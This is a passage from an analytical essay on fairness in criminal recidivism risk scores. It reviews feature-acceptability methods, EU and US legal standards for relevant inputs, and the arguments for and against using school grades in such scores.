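Some researchers have tried to turn the choice of features into a calculation. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues define a model's process fairness as the share of people who accept every feature it uses:

process fairness = (people who accept all the features) / (people asked)

In a 2016 survey, 95 percent of people thought it fair to use prior offenses and 44 percent thought it fair to use age. A model's score is the share of people who think all its features are fair, so a model with both features can score at most 0.44. If everyone who rejected prior offenses accepted age, it would score 0.39. Adding a feature can never raise the score, because it can only give people another reason to object.

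People may change their minds about a feature when they learn what it does, so the score has two other versions. If a feature makes the model more accurate, the second version also counts people who would accept it for that reason. The share who accept age then rises from 44 to 61 percent. If a feature increases racial disparity, the third version counts only people who would accept it anyway, and the share for age falls to 32 percent.

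| Model | Accuracy | Basic score | Score allowing for accuracy | Score allowing for disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 55.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prior offenses only | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Most accurate | 68.1% | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

A designer can use the scores to set a minimum level of acceptance, then look for the most accurate model that meets it. In the 2018 version, the strictest minimum allowed no features. Lowering it slightly let in prior offenses, and then details of the charge and juvenile felonies. Once the minimum was low enough to allow age, the best model dropped the charge details and juvenile felonies and used only prior offenses and age. An approving body that reviews features one at a time could miss this, because lowering the minimum can remove features from the best set as well as add them.

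The method assumes that people can judge features separately and that one objection is enough to reject a model. It also ignores how much weight each feature has, so someone who objects to grades counts as rejecting a model even if grades barely affect its scores. The result depends on how the designers describe the features. If they list "work and education" as one feature, the survey doesn't measure what people think about grades.

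The rule for deciding whether a feature "increases accuracy" can also credit a redundant feature. In 2016, the researchers compared a model with the feature to the same model without it, which measures incremental validity. In 2018, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared a model that used only that feature with a model that used none. Under the 2018 rule, grades in the earlier invented example would have counted as improving accuracy, even though they added nothing beyond prior arrests. The researchers report that other reasonable choices gave similar results on their data, but the results could differ for a tool with many overlapping questions.

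Bian and You add that the scores can carry over the prejudices of the people surveyed and would need updating as opinions change.

In Broward County, the models with high process fairness also had similar error rates for white and nonwhite defendants. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the widely accepted features carried little information about race, and they warn that this may not be true of other data. It may be unclear even for these records, because the 2021 study found that prior offenses were one of the strongest proxies for discrimination. The two studies used different measures, so researchers who claim that a feature carries no information about race need to specify how they measured that information.

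### Admissible machine learning

Mukhopadhyay (2021), in *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning*, offers a method that needs no survey. "Admissible" here means acceptable to regulators and has nothing to do with the rules of evidence, but the method does begin with relevance. It has four steps:

1. List the protected traits, such as race, gender and age.
2. Give each feature a relevance score, based on how much a standard prediction program relies on it.
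3. Give each feature a "safety index", which measures how much it helps to predict the outcome for someone who already knows the protected traits.
4. Plot the two scores against each other, and flag features that are low on either one.

The safety index comes from information theory. If Y is the outcome, X the feature and S the protected traits, then:

safety index = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, X)

H is again entropy, here the uncertainty that remains about the outcome. To estimate the index, a researcher trains one model on the protected traits alone and another on the traits plus the feature. Suppose the first model gave a defendant a 40 percent chance of rearrest, the second gave 50 percent, and the defendant was rearrested. The feature's value for that person is log₂(50/40), or 0.32. The index is the average of these values over everyone, including the people for whom the feature made the prediction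 worse.

Mukhopadhyay tried the method on US census records, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The method flagged "relationship", a feature that records whether someone is a husband, wife, child or other relative in the household. It was a strong predictor, but mostly because it repeated information about sex, age and marital status. A model without it was just as accurate, at about 83.5 percent.

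A feature can have a high safety index and still overlap heavily with a protected trait. Suppose 80 percent of one racial group has a certain feature and only 20 percent of another does. Within each group, half of the people with the feature are rearrested, compared with a fifth of those without it. The feature is strongly associated with race, but it also predicts rearrest among people of the same race, so it can have a high safety index. Prior arrests could easily pass as safe for this reason. A feature that has no connection with race but predicts rearrest only weakly will get a low index and look unsafe.

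A follow-up test has a similar gap. It measures how much the protected traits still reveal about a model's predictions once the approved features are known. In the census example, the result was 0.195 with "relationship" in the model and 0.00042 without it. This drop doesn't by itself show an improvement, because any model that uses only the approved features will get a result close to zero. Those features fully determine its predictions, so the result would be close to zero even if one of them were a near-perfect proxy for race.

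The method also went wrong on COMPAS data, in a way that any purely statistical test could. It selected two features from the Broward County data, "event" and "end", and a model using them was 93 percent accurate, which is suspiciously high given that the best of the 512 models reached 68 percent. Mukhopadhyay notes that the source of the data doesn't define the two features, and takes "end" to be the number of days until a person's first event or the end of the study. If so, nobody could know it when deciding whether to release a defendant, and the model was probably predicting the outcome from information about the outcome. On another version of the data, with 22 hand-picked features, the method was 72 percent accurate, which is much more believable.

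Mukhopadhyay advises against automatically deleting the features that the plot flags, and would let policymakers and judges decide whether to remove them, with help from experts in the field. It seems right for them to decide on the features the plot does not flag as well.

### Testing what a trained model relies on

The methods above examine the features that go into a model. Others examine the finished model using attribution, which divides a score into the contributions of each feature. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and Yao, 2024) uses attribution to check whether a model relies on the same features for two groups. Bian and You caution that the result depends on which attribution technique researchers choose.

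Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, make the comparison person by person, using data on credit, income and mortgages. They match each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances and the same actual outcome. They start from the values of an average applicant, move step by step to each person's own values, and add up how much each feature changes the score along the way. Both people in a pair get the same starting point, because different starting points could create a difference unrelated to the model. Finally, they scale the two lists of contributions to the same length and measure the distance between them, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for opposite ones.

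On a set of German credit records, three common methods for equalizing outcomes between men and women left about 90 percent of people with the same prediction as their match but noticeably different contributions. Training a model to reduce these differences lowered the share to 17 percent. That model had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.74 for a model with no fairness constraints.

Some of those differences may not be unfair. Suppose a formula adds one point for each unit of income above the average and one for each unit of job time above the average. Ann is 0.1 above average on income and exactly average on job time, and Ben is the reverse. The formula gives them the same score, and their finances are almost identical. But Ann's score comes entirely from income and Ben's entirely from job time, so after scaling, the distance between them is 0.71. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences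 between matched people can raise the measure even if a model treats both groups alike, and they rely on close matches to keep this effect small. Even a close match may not be enough for people near the average, such as Ann and Ben.

Matching people on the actual outcome is also harder for bail than the method assumes, because people who stay in jail have no record of conduct after release. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down. The method requires a table of features to match people on, so researchers could not apply it directly to a language model reading a report.

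These tests cannot replace a decision about which features to allow. A model that took points off for poor grades, or for large feet, could pass if it treated both groups the same way. Attribution also cannot find a feature that the designers have deleted. If suspension and leaving school early are proxies for grades, the list of contributions will show only suspension and leaving early, and someone has to recognize that they stand in for grades.

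## Which other laws require a score's inputs to be relevant?

Several laws outside the courtroom already limit which facts about a person an organization may use. European data-protection law requires personal data to be relevant to the purpose they are used for. The EU's AI Act bans some scores that rely on data from unrelated parts of life, or that predict crime from a profile alone. In the United States, insurance regulators and state legislatures restrict particular inputs. The European laws show how a legislature could write a stricter standard than Rule 401, though they don't bind American courts.

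### Data that are necessary for a purpose

Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of their use. Like Rule 401, this makes relevance depend on what someone is trying to find out. But the data must also be necessary. According to the law's preamble, an organization should use personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means.

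A French rail company made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that the company did not appear to need this information to sell a ticket, since it could address people politely without it.

A necessity test would exclude more features than Rule 401 does. In the invented example where school grades added no information beyond prior arrests, grades were relevant on their own, but a tool that already used arrests would not need them. A developer would have a stronger argument for using the school and work problems in the New York data, because they still predicted rearrest after controlling for criminal involvement. The GDPR sets no minimum improvement in prediction, so a regulator would have to judge whether a slightly better prediction justified asking about someone's school years.

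The organization that decides why and how to use the data faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it breaks the rule. It must also be able to show that it complies. In Iowa, by contrast, Demetrias Martin lost his appeal because he had no evidence that the risk tool was unsound.

When police, prosecutors and criminal courts deal with crime, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. It requires the data they use to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive", which seems to allow slightly more marginally useful facts than the GDPR does.

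The GDPR covers most commercial scores. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* discusses a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In 2023, the Court of Justice classified SCHUFA's credit scoring as profiling. The method relies on the assumption that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics, as recidivism scores do. The court also held that such a score can count as an automated decision, even if a different company decides whether to grant the loan. Lenders therefore can't always avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions by having an employee sign off.

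These rules may change. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Links that an insurer can explain

American states generally forbid insurance rates that are "unfairly discriminatory". Actuaries, who calculate the rates, have traditionally accepted a factor if it is associated with higher costs, and their professional standard on classifying risks does not require them to show that the factor causes those costs. This test is close to the one for relevance in Rule 401.

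Some regulators want more than a correlation between a variable and losses. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the state regulators, has published guidance on reviewing insurers' predictive models. It recommends asking the insurer for a rational explanation of how each variable relates to losses. The explanation should be plausible and clear to an educated layperson, but the insurer does not have to prove cause and effect. The guidance does not bind the states.

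School grades would probably pass this test. Many American car insurers already give discounts to students with good grades, and the usual explanation is that conscientious students drive more carefully. A developer could explain a link between grades and crime in much the same way. But people can produce such explanations whether or not they are true, as the wolves and huskies example showed.

Some states restrict particular variables. In 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services barred car insurers from using a driver's occupation or level of education to set rates, unless they could satisfy the department that the resulting rates were not unfairly discriminatory. The rule concerns the level of education a driver has reached, so it doesn't obviously cover grades.

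California also regulates the weights. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, car insurers must give the most weight to driving record, then to miles driven each year, and then to years of driving experience. Any other factor needs the insurance commissioner's approval and a "substantial relationship to the risk of loss". A similar law for recidivism scores might let developers use grades but require that grades count for less than prior convictions. Nobody could enforce that law on a tool whose weights are secret, such as COMPAS.

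### Data from an unrelated part of life

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans what the EU calls social scoring. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behavior or personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal if the score leads to unfavorable treatment in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected", or to unfavorable treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

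This ban and the Act's ban on some crime predictions have applied since February 2, 2025, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of both bans unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An independent guide to the Act, *Chapter II*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

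The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the bans, but they are not binding. The Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

In one example in the guidelines, a public agency scores unemployed people to decide who should get help finding work. The European Commission treats age and education as relevant to that decision, but sees no apparent connection with marital status, chronic illness or addiction. In another example, an authority uses level of education as a sign of fraud in applications for student housing grants. The Commission thinks education is neither relevant nor justified there.

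The Commission cites no data for its judgment that education matters for one decision and not for the other, though the distinction could make sense. If less educated students did commit more housing-grant fraud, their education would be relevant under Rule 401. The Commission also sees no connection between addiction and needing help to find work, and an employment counselor might disagree. It accepts that people's behavior in a refugee camp is relevant to decisions about their later employment, which is at least as debatable. A test of "apparent connection" depends heavily on what seems obvious to the person applying it.

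The guidelines' argument about people's expectations is more persuasive. The Commission observes that using data from an unrelated context usually goes against what people could reasonably expect, and a defendant could make the same objection to a risk score that used his school grades.

If a regulator investigates, the companies or agencies that supply and use the system must show that it processes only data related to the context of the score and that any unfavorable treatment is justified and proportionate. Having a human make the final decision does not exempt them if the AI's output plays a sufficiently important part in it.

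The ban may exclude grades from a recidivism score, because a school gives grades to report on a pupil's work, which has little apparent connection with a bail hearing. COMPAS gets them by asking the defendant, so its maker could argue that the data come from the criminal case. That argument is weak, because the ban also refers to the context in which the data were generated, and because any organization could otherwise avoid the ban by sending people a questionnaire.

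Proportionality is a problem for grades too. The Commission objects to a city that withdraws public benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late. A poor grade isn't even minor misbehavior, so a defendant could argue that any extra jail time for it is disproportionate.

A developer would have a stronger defense if a statute named schooling as relevant. The Commission exempts scoring for a specific, legitimate purpose that complies with EU and national law, especially if that law specifies which data are relevant. For example, an EU directive requires consumer lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other finances, and forbids them to get it from social networks. A European country with a law like Indiana's, which requires presentence reports to cover education, could make a good case for including grades.

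The Commission also exempts scoring by police and other law enforcement authorities, provided that the data are relevant to preventing, detecting or punishing crime and the treatment is proportionate. This exemption could allow a score to use grades if a correlation with rearrest were enough to make them relevant, but the Commission does not say how strong or direct the connection must be. The ban also covers only AI systems, so a simple points table might fall outside it regardless of the features it used.

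### Facts directly linked to a crime

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act separately bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based "solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of that person's personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to a system that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". According to the Act's preamble, authorities should judge people on their actual behavior.

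The Commission would ban a tool that predicted terrorism solely from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It would probably also ban a police tool that rated children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend had a high score. Adding the crime rate where a person lives does not make a prediction based only on profiling lawful. A tool that used only COMPAS's questions about friends, relatives and neighborhood would risk being banned.

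But COMPAS also uses criminal history, and the word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A tool can avoid it by also relying on other elements, as long as these are "real, substantial and meaningful". One of the Commission's examples of a lawful tool closely resembles an American risk score. It helps a judge decide whether to hold someone accused of a serious crime in pretrial detention, and it is trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with factors such as age group, social behavior, income and employment status. The Commission also accepts a tool for early release that supports a human assessment of a prisoner's past crimes and progress toward rehabilitation.

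Income and employment have no direct link to any crime, so the Commission must mean that the assessment as a whole needs such a link, not each input. On this reading, a European judge could use a score that included school grades, as long as the judge also assessed solid facts about the alleged crime.

The Court of Justice might disagree. The exception is about a person's involvement in a crime, whereas a judge at a detention hearing also has to predict future crimes. Proof that a man committed a burglary in May is directly linked to that burglary, but it doesn't show whether he will commit another in June. A strict court could limit the exception to investigations of particular crimes. Even then, the developer of a tool that relied heavily on past convictions could argue that the tool's predictions were not based "solely" on profiling.

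Tools that fall outside the ban must still meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes tools for assessing the risk of reoffending. An authority that controls the data going into such a tool will have to make sure the data are relevant to the tool's purpose. According to EUR-Lex, these rules apply from December 2, 2027, and public authorities' existing systems must comply by August 2, 2030.

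This requirement is closer to Rule 401 than either ban is, because it applies to the inputs of lawful tools. It could affect OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending that the Dutch probation service has used and that the Commission mentions in its guidelines. The original version of OxRec, developed with Swedish data, used years of education as an input. The Act does not define "relevant", so regulators will have to decide whether predicting reoffending is enough to make education relevant.

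### State rules on recidivism tools

American states regulate the inputs of recidivism tools more directly, but they disagree on what to exclude. Nguyen and colleagues searched statutes, regulations and court decisions and found a consensus only that tools should not use race or national origin. Regulations in Pennsylvania and California list both age and sex as risk factors, while those in Illinois and Oregon include neither. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin justices defended the use of sex, whereas a New Jersey statute prohibits discrimination by gender, race, ethnicity or socioeconomic status in officials' advice on whether to release someone before trial.

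An Illinois statute comes closest to addressing the question about school grades. It requires the state's risk tool not to discriminate on the basis of race, gender, "educational level", socioeconomic status or neighborhood. Nguyen and colleagues think this is a rule about outcomes. If so, a tool could use schooling as an input as long as it did not, for instance, systematically overestimate the risk of people who left school early.

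But they read New Jersey's similarly worded law as clearly against using gender as an input. It is hard to see why one statute should restrict inputs and the other only outcomes. The more natural reading is that a tool discriminates on the basis of level of education if it adds points for a low level. On that reading, Illinois excludes level of education however well it predicts rearrest. Grades differ from level of education, but a court might still reject them as a substitute for it.

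Some of the contradictions are weaker than they look. New York law requires officials who assess sex offenders to consider the offender's age at the first sex offense. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), in which the plaintiffs wanted to show that COMPAS penalized juvenile offenders for being young. A federal court in New York let an expert inspect the data behind the tool, but it did not forbid tools to count age.

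New York's rule on age is a better example of conflict. Northpointe's 2012 guide reported that the state did not allow pretrial tools to use age at all. Even that conflict may be defensible, because a state can reasonably treat age differently when deciding on bail and when assessing a convicted sex offender. A disagreement between two states about the same decision is harder to justify, unless they have different goals for it.

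California's law on pretrial tools relies mainly on disclosure. It requires information about a tool's "line items, scoring, and weighting", its accuracy by race, gender and type of offense, and any unequal effect by income. Under such a rule, a defendant could find out how many points a D average added to his score, but could not have the question removed merely by showing that it was irrelevant. None of the state rules that Nguyen and colleagues quote requires a developer to explain why each input belongs in the tool, though the guidance on insurance recommends such an explanation.

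### Which standards would admit school grades?

The table lists the standards roughly from the loosest to the strictest. The answers assume that people with poor grades are rearrested at a higher rate. The New York data suggest this but do not prove it, because they combine school with work.

| What an input needs | Closest legal example | Would it admit school grades? |
|---|---|---|
| Any correlation with the outcome | Rule 401 | Yes |
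| A correlation that someone can explain | Guidance for US insurance regulators | Probably |
| Necessity for the purpose | GDPR | Only if they add enough to the other inputs |
| An origin in a related context | AI Act, social scoring | Probably not, unless a law names schooling as relevant |
| A direct link to criminal conduct | A stricter version of the AI Act's exception for crime predictions | No |

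The Commission interprets the AI Act's ban on crime prediction as allowing inputs with no direct link to a crime alongside facts that have one, so the ban does not belong in the last row. To exclude grades, a legislature would have to require a direct link for every input, which would also exclude age, one of the best predictors in New York.

The order is only approximate, because a feature can pass a strict test and fail a looser one. Suppose people arrested on Tuesdays had a higher rate of rearrest. The day of arrest would pass a test of context because it comes from the criminal case, but nobody could explain why it mattered. School grades would fail the test of context because they come from another part of life, though their link to rearrest is easy to explain. A legislature that wanted to exclude both features would need to require an explanation as well as a related context.

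## Should school grades be left out of risk scores?

The legal standards conflict on school grades, so whoever approves a risk score has to weigh the arguments directly. Critics say that grades are old and unreliable, that they reflect race and family background, and that using them adds a penalty to an earlier disadvantage. Defenders reply that grades may improve predictions, that they can help a defendant as well as harm him, and that a judge who doesn't see them may rely on something worse.

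### Old grades, reported from memory

A 45-year-old defendant who answers the COMPAS question about grades is describing schoolwork he finished more than 25 years ago, and staff usually have only his word for it. A transcript would confirm the grades, but they would still be decades old. A court could count grades only for defendants under, say, 21, but grades would then affect only people who were recently children and have had little time to show anything else.

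Grades from different years also don't mean the same thing. Chalkbeat's *High school grades are up, but test scores aren’t* reports that American students of all backgrounds have been earning higher grades, while math and reading scores at the end of high school were slightly lower in 2019 than in 2009. Scores may have fallen partly because fewer weak students now drop out before taking the tests, but that doesn't explain why grades rose. If teachers have become more generous, a tool that treats every B alike will make older defendants look like worse students than they were.

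### Do grades reflect race and family background?

According to Chalkbeat, white and Asian students have higher average grades than Black and Hispanic students, and the gaps have changed little in three decades.

The evidence on family background is more limited. The Nation's Report Card's *Results from the 2005 High School Transcript Study* gives average grades in core academic subjects by the education of the student's better-educated parent. The average was 2.56 if neither parent had finished high school, 2.61 if one had, and 2.73 if one had some further education. The first and last averages differ by about a sixth of a letter grade. The comparison leaves out the children of college graduates and students who dropped out of high school, and education is only a rough guide to income. Critics who call grades a proxy for income would need better figures to support that claim.

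Another table from the same study complicates the objection about race. It gives the average score on a national mathematics test for each quarter of graduates, ranked by grades.

| Grades | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 135 | 117 | 119 |
| Second quarter | 150 | 129 | 131 |
| Third quarter | 160 | 140 | 136 |
| Highest quarter | 181 | 147 | 159 |

Black graduates with grades in the highest quarter did about as well on the test as white graduates with grades in the second-lowest quarter. One likely reason is that schools differ in what they teach and how strictly they grade. Education Week (2025) reported that in the 2021–22 school year, 42 percent of high schools with mostly Black or Latino students offered computer science, compared with 54 percent of those with few Black or Latino students. Grades partly measure a student against his classmates, so they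 can hide some of the difference between a good school and a bad one. A risk score that used test results instead of grades would probably reveal more about a defendant's race.

Discipline records are a clearer case than grades, and COMPAS counts suspension and expulsion in the same scale as grades. In 2020–21, Black boys were 8 percent of students but 18 percent of those suspended out of school, according to federal figures in EdTrust's *What the Most Recent CRDC Can Tell Us About Student Discipline*. Their suspension rate was therefore about two and a half times the rate for everyone else. Students with disabilities were 17 percent of students and 29 percent of those suspended, or about twice the rate for others. The US government published its 2023–24 data this September as raw files, without its usual summary. In November, *Look Again* (Gopalan, Frankenberg and Morgan, 2026) analyzed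 the new files and again found inequities in discipline.

A risk score that leaves out suspensions but keeps grades would still partly reflect suspensions. Students who have been suspended from school are likely to have worse grades afterward, according to ABC News' *10 years after Ferguson, Black students still are kicked out of school*.

People disagree about the cause of the gap in discipline and what to do about it. In August, the US Department of Education told schools not to favor or disfavor students by race in discipline. O'Neil (2026), in *Department of Education to No Longer Require School Discipline Policies That Discriminate*, quotes an official who said the pursuit of "equity" had forced schools to treat students differently by race. EdTrust, which campaigns for racial equity in schools, answered in *Ignoring Race Does Not Make School Discipline Race Neutral* (2026) that schools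 cannot reduce racial disparities by ignoring race. A suspension carries information about race whichever side is right. But if teachers suspend Black students for conduct they overlook in white students, the record is also an inaccurate measure of how the students behaved.

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson rejects excluding features on the grounds that they correlate with race. She calls this strategy superficial at best and counterproductive at worst, because every prediction uses the past to guess the future, and the past was unequal. This is a strong argument against removing every proxy for race, which in Broward County would have meant removing age and prior offenses, the source of most of the predictive power. It is a weaker argument for keeping grades, since nobody has shown how much accuracy a score would lose without them.

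### Adding to an earlier injustice

Even an accurate school record can be the result of unfair treatment. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the law professor Hellman (2020) argues that this should affect how other people use the record. She gives the example of Aliyah, whose school in a poor neighborhood was bad because the authorities divided money unfairly. Aliyah now lacks the skills that employers want. An employer who turns her down for that reason makes the effects of the injustice worse, even though the employer did not cause it.

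In Hellman's account, someone compounds an injustice when he takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as his reason for acting and his action deepens or prolongs the harm. A life insurer does this when it charges a woman more because her husband beat her and she is therefore more likely to die. A court would do the same if it lengthened a man's sentence because of the poor grades he got at a neglected school.

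Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, and that other reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone may leave a violent partner even if the partner is violent because of abuse he suffered himself. She accepts that in hiring, her principle might help only applicants who are slightly less qualified than their competitors.

One difficulty is that a court rarely knows why a defendant got poor grades. He may have gone to a bad school, or to a good one and done no work. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely an action is to compound an injustice, the stronger the reason against it. She leaves open whether people also have a reason to avoid compounding bad luck that nobody caused. She imagines Brett, whose father and brother are in prison, and asks whether a parole board should count their crimes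 against him. If people do have such a reason, the argument also covers a student who got poor grades because he was often ill.

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) doubts that Hellman has found a separate wrong. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release, and one man does badly because he was abused as a child. Eidelson thinks the state may use the result, because its only purpose is to judge whether the man is prone to violence, and the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Using a history of abuse as a feature would be more troubling, because the state would be exploiting the abuse itself and might seem to accept it.

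It is hard to decide which of these two cases grades resemble, because existing studies don't separate two explanations for why grades predict rearrest. Grades may reflect self-control, which would make them like the personality test. Or neglected schools may leave people unable to find work, in which case the value of grades to a court would depend on that neglect.

Hellman's argument seems stronger for courts than for employers, though. Aliyah's employer can say that somebody else neglected her school. A state that runs both the schools and the courts can't easily say that. It is odd for a state to give a child a worse education than he was entitled to and then cite the result as a reason to keep him in prison. Eidelson's test case is different, because the state did not abuse the prisoner.

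Eidelson prefers to judge a practice by its effect on future inequality, so it would not matter how any individual came by his grades. When opportunities differ sharply by race, people come to expect less of the disadvantaged group, its members adapt to those expectations, and the harm spreads to relatives and neighbors. On this view, an approving body should compare the decisions a court would make with and without grades in the score, and check which version leaves a larger racial gap.

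Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, also rejects Hellman's explanation. He thinks a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off better explains her examples. If he is right, a man who went to a neglected school would have much the same complaint whether a court lengthened his sentence because of his grades or his age. Deleting grades would do little to satisfy this duty, because a court would have to treat such people less harshly whatever features it used to score them.

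### What defendants and judges might lose

It is plausible but unproven that grades predict rearrest. School and work problems together predicted rearrest well in New York, but none of the LSI-R items that predicted it in Pennsylvania concerned education.

Defenders of grades have a better point about people who did well at school. In the earlier invented example, the estimated risk was 45.5 percent for the 440 defendants with poor grades and 35.7 percent for the other 560. If the designers delete grades and have no other information, everyone gets an estimate of 40 percent, which helps the 440 and hurts the 560. If a court released only people with a risk below 38 percent, deleting grades would keep those 560 in jail. Some of them may have grown up poor and worked hard for decent grades.

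Critics can answer that the benefit of counting good grades would go disproportionately to groups with higher grades. How much this matters depends on how the court uses the score. Suppose 48 percent of one racial group and 40 percent of another have poor grades. With the estimates above, the average risk would be 40.4 percent for the first group and 39.6 percent for the second, a difference of less than one percentage point. But under a strict cut-off of 38 percent, the court would detain 48 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, a difference of eight points.

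The claim that judges would guess from worse cues also has some basis. Eidelson describes how decision makers who can't observe a trait they care about tend to substitute a visible one, such as race. A judge who knows nothing about a defendant's schooling might judge him by his speech or clothes. However, deleting grades from a formula doesn't hide them from the judge. In Indiana, presentence reports must cover education. A judge who already has a man's age and criminal record also has less need to guess. To be convincing, defenders would need evidence that judges without grades make worse or more biased decisions.

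### Other systems that have used school records

Police, a grant agency, lenders and car insurers have all used school records to judge people, and the reactions have varied widely.

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office kept a list of children it thought might become criminals. The Tampa Bay Times revealed the list in November 2020. Deputies combined school records on grades, attendance and discipline with state records on child abuse and the sheriff's own files, then rated children in 16 categories. Either one D on a report card or three absences in a quarter was enough for the label "at risk". The list had 420 names, from schools with more than 30,000 students, so a single D cannot have been enough to put a child on it. The sheriff's office did not tell the children or their parents, and the superintendent of schools said he had not known the data was being used this way.

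The sheriff's office said the list helped deputies in schools offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as fishing trips and clothes. Under its contract with the school board, deputies were similarly supposed to find students "in need of services", according to Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program*. But the office's own manual described young people "destined for a life of crime", according to an open letter from the PASCO Coalition (2021), which opposed the program. Under the manual, deputies were also expected to gather information about the activities and friends of "priority offenders" at school, and to visit the homes of the students most at risk.

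The criminologist David Kennedy, whose research the manual cited, told the Tampa Bay Times that no information about a child could show that he would become a criminal. Kennedy expected the method to flag many children, most of whom would never get into serious trouble. A civil rights lawyer warned of a "circular effect", in which deputies would pay more attention to flagged children, who would then face more discipline. In Pasco, Black students and students with disabilities were already twice as likely as others to be suspended or referred to the police.

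The European Commission's example of an agency that treats education as a sign of housing-grant fraud closely resembles a real case in the Netherlands. DUO, the agency that pays student grants there, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents. It chose whose address to check with a risk profile that included age, distance from the parents' home and type of education. Students in vocational courses scored higher than those at universities. In 2024, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that DUO had discriminated because it had no adequate justification for these distinctions. The government set aside €61 million to compensate about 10,000 students.

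An investigation is less serious than a prison sentence, but using type of education to choose whom to investigate can make a weak feature look strong. If an agency mostly checks vocational students, it will find most of its fraud among them, even if university students cheat just as often.

The evidence from lending is more mixed. Upstart, an American online lender, considered where applicants had studied as well as their credit history. In 2019, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published the company's test results, showing that its model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, at lower average interest rates. In 2020, an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, compared loan offers for hypothetical applicants who differed only in their college. It found that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500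 more on a five-year loan of $30,000 than a graduate of New York University.

Both findings can be true, because a lender using a model can lend to more people overall and still charge some of them more for having gone to a particular college. Hellman gives a reason to worry about the borrowers who are charged more. She imagines a man who earns less because employers discriminate against Black applicants, and notes that discrimination might also explain why he chose a two-year college instead of a four-year one. If so, a lender that judged him by his education instead of his income would still be holding the effects of discrimination against him. But she doesn't want lenders to give up on new data, which could help people they have so far turned away.

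Discounts for good students have caused much less controversy. Car insurers commonly require at least a B average for the discount and ask for a report card or transcript as proof. California, which regulates rating factors strictly, lets insurers consider academic standing.

A good-student discount can have the same effect as a penalty on drivers who don't get it, even though it looks kinder. Suppose an insurer needs an average of $2,000 from each young driver, and half of them qualify for 10 percent off. It has to raise the standard price to about $2,105, so the good students pay $1,895 and the rest pay $105 more than they would without the discount. Similarly, if designers of a risk score lower the estimates for people with good grades, they have to raise those for everyone else, or the score will underestimate the overall risk.

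Differences in race and family background can't explain why people accept the discount but condemned the list in Pasco, because both used grades. Predictive accuracy doesn't explain it either, because the public saw little evidence of how well any of these systems predicted, apart from what Upstart provided.

The consequences are a better explanation. A driver without the discount pays more, while a child on the sheriff's list faced deputies looking for signs of crime. Drivers also know about the discount, and they can prove their grades, improve them, or choose another insurer. The children in Pasco could do little about a list they had never heard of, and some of the facts on it, such as abuse by a parent, were outside their control. DUO's profile was also secret, and it exposed students to an accusation of fraud.

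By these standards, a recidivism score that uses grades is much closer to the sheriff's list than to the discount. People can lose their freedom because of it, an adult can't improve his old grades, and a defendant can't go to another court. Publishing the score's weights would end the secrecy but leave these other problems in place.

### Punishment, release and services

The case for using grades is weakest when a court decides how severely to punish someone. If the sentence should match the defendant's blame, his grades are immaterial, and having attended a neglected school is more likely to be a reason for leniency. If the sentence should also prevent future crimes, grades could become material, but Hellman's objection is strongest here, because the state would be keeping someone in prison longer because of his schooling. Congress has discouraged the use of education in setting federal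 prison terms. It would be reasonable to leave grades out of any score that affects the length of a sentence.

Decisions about release before trial are harder because they require estimating what a defendant will do in the next few weeks or months. Hellman allows other reasons to outweigh hers, and preventing serious violence could be one. But a developer would have to show that grades improve predictions of violence over that short period when the score already uses age and criminal record. The developer should also report how many people would be released or detained because of grades alone, and how those numbers differ by race. Without these results, an approving body has no good reason to allow grades in the score.

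For parole decisions, prisons have newer information than school grades. Finishing a reading course or learning a trade is better evidence of a prisoner's present prospects than his grades at 16. He also has some control over whether he does these things, if the prison offers enough places. If a tool gave credit for courses that weren't open to everyone, it would again put some prisoners at a disadvantage for something they couldn't control.

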